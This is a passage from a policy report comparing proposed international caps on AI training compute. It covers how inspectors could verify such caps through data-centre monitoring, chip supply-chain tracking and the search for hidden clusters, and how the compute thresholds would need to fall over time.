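| Al Ramiah and others | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and others | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP a second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP a second |

The highest limit on training compute is a thousand times the lowest. Scher's and Al Ramiah's limits would prohibit training any model large enough to come under SB 53, while the other two would allow some of those models with a licence. A cluster would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at Miotti's speed limit, but about four months at Aguirre's.

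### What an agreement would have to verify

Under any of these limits, governments would have to confirm that known data centres follow the rules, that new chips go only to monitored sites, and that nobody has a large hidden cluster. Inspectors could check the known data centres by using cameras, measuring power and network use, and rerunning declared work. If they still had doubts, they could switch the chips off.

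Tracking new chips is feasible for now because so few companies make them. One Dutch company, ASML, produces the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, and three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A site with 10,000 H100s can usually be recognised in satellite images, because it draws about ten megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 of the chips fit in a 12-metre container.

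The choice of limit therefore affects how easily a country could cheat. The next table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Hidden chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9½ months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |

A country could break the lowest limit in a month with a site that satellites would probably miss. Breaking the highest limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, within a year would take nearly 100,000 chips, which would be difficult to hide, although Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule it out. But a limit that high offers little protection if smaller models are already dangerous.

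Like a national threshold, an international limit would have to fall as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the fastest rate, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to 10²⁴ in seven months. Barnett therefore expects that a restraint lasting more than a few months would also have to limit some AI research, which would be harder for inspectors to observe than a data centre.

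Governments would also have to trust one another's checks, including at military sites that neither the United States nor China would want to open. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how the two governments would establish that trust or respond to a violation. An agreement would be much harder to enforce after someone had trained a model too dangerous to use, because a few chips could run it and no inspector could prove that a government had deleted every copy.
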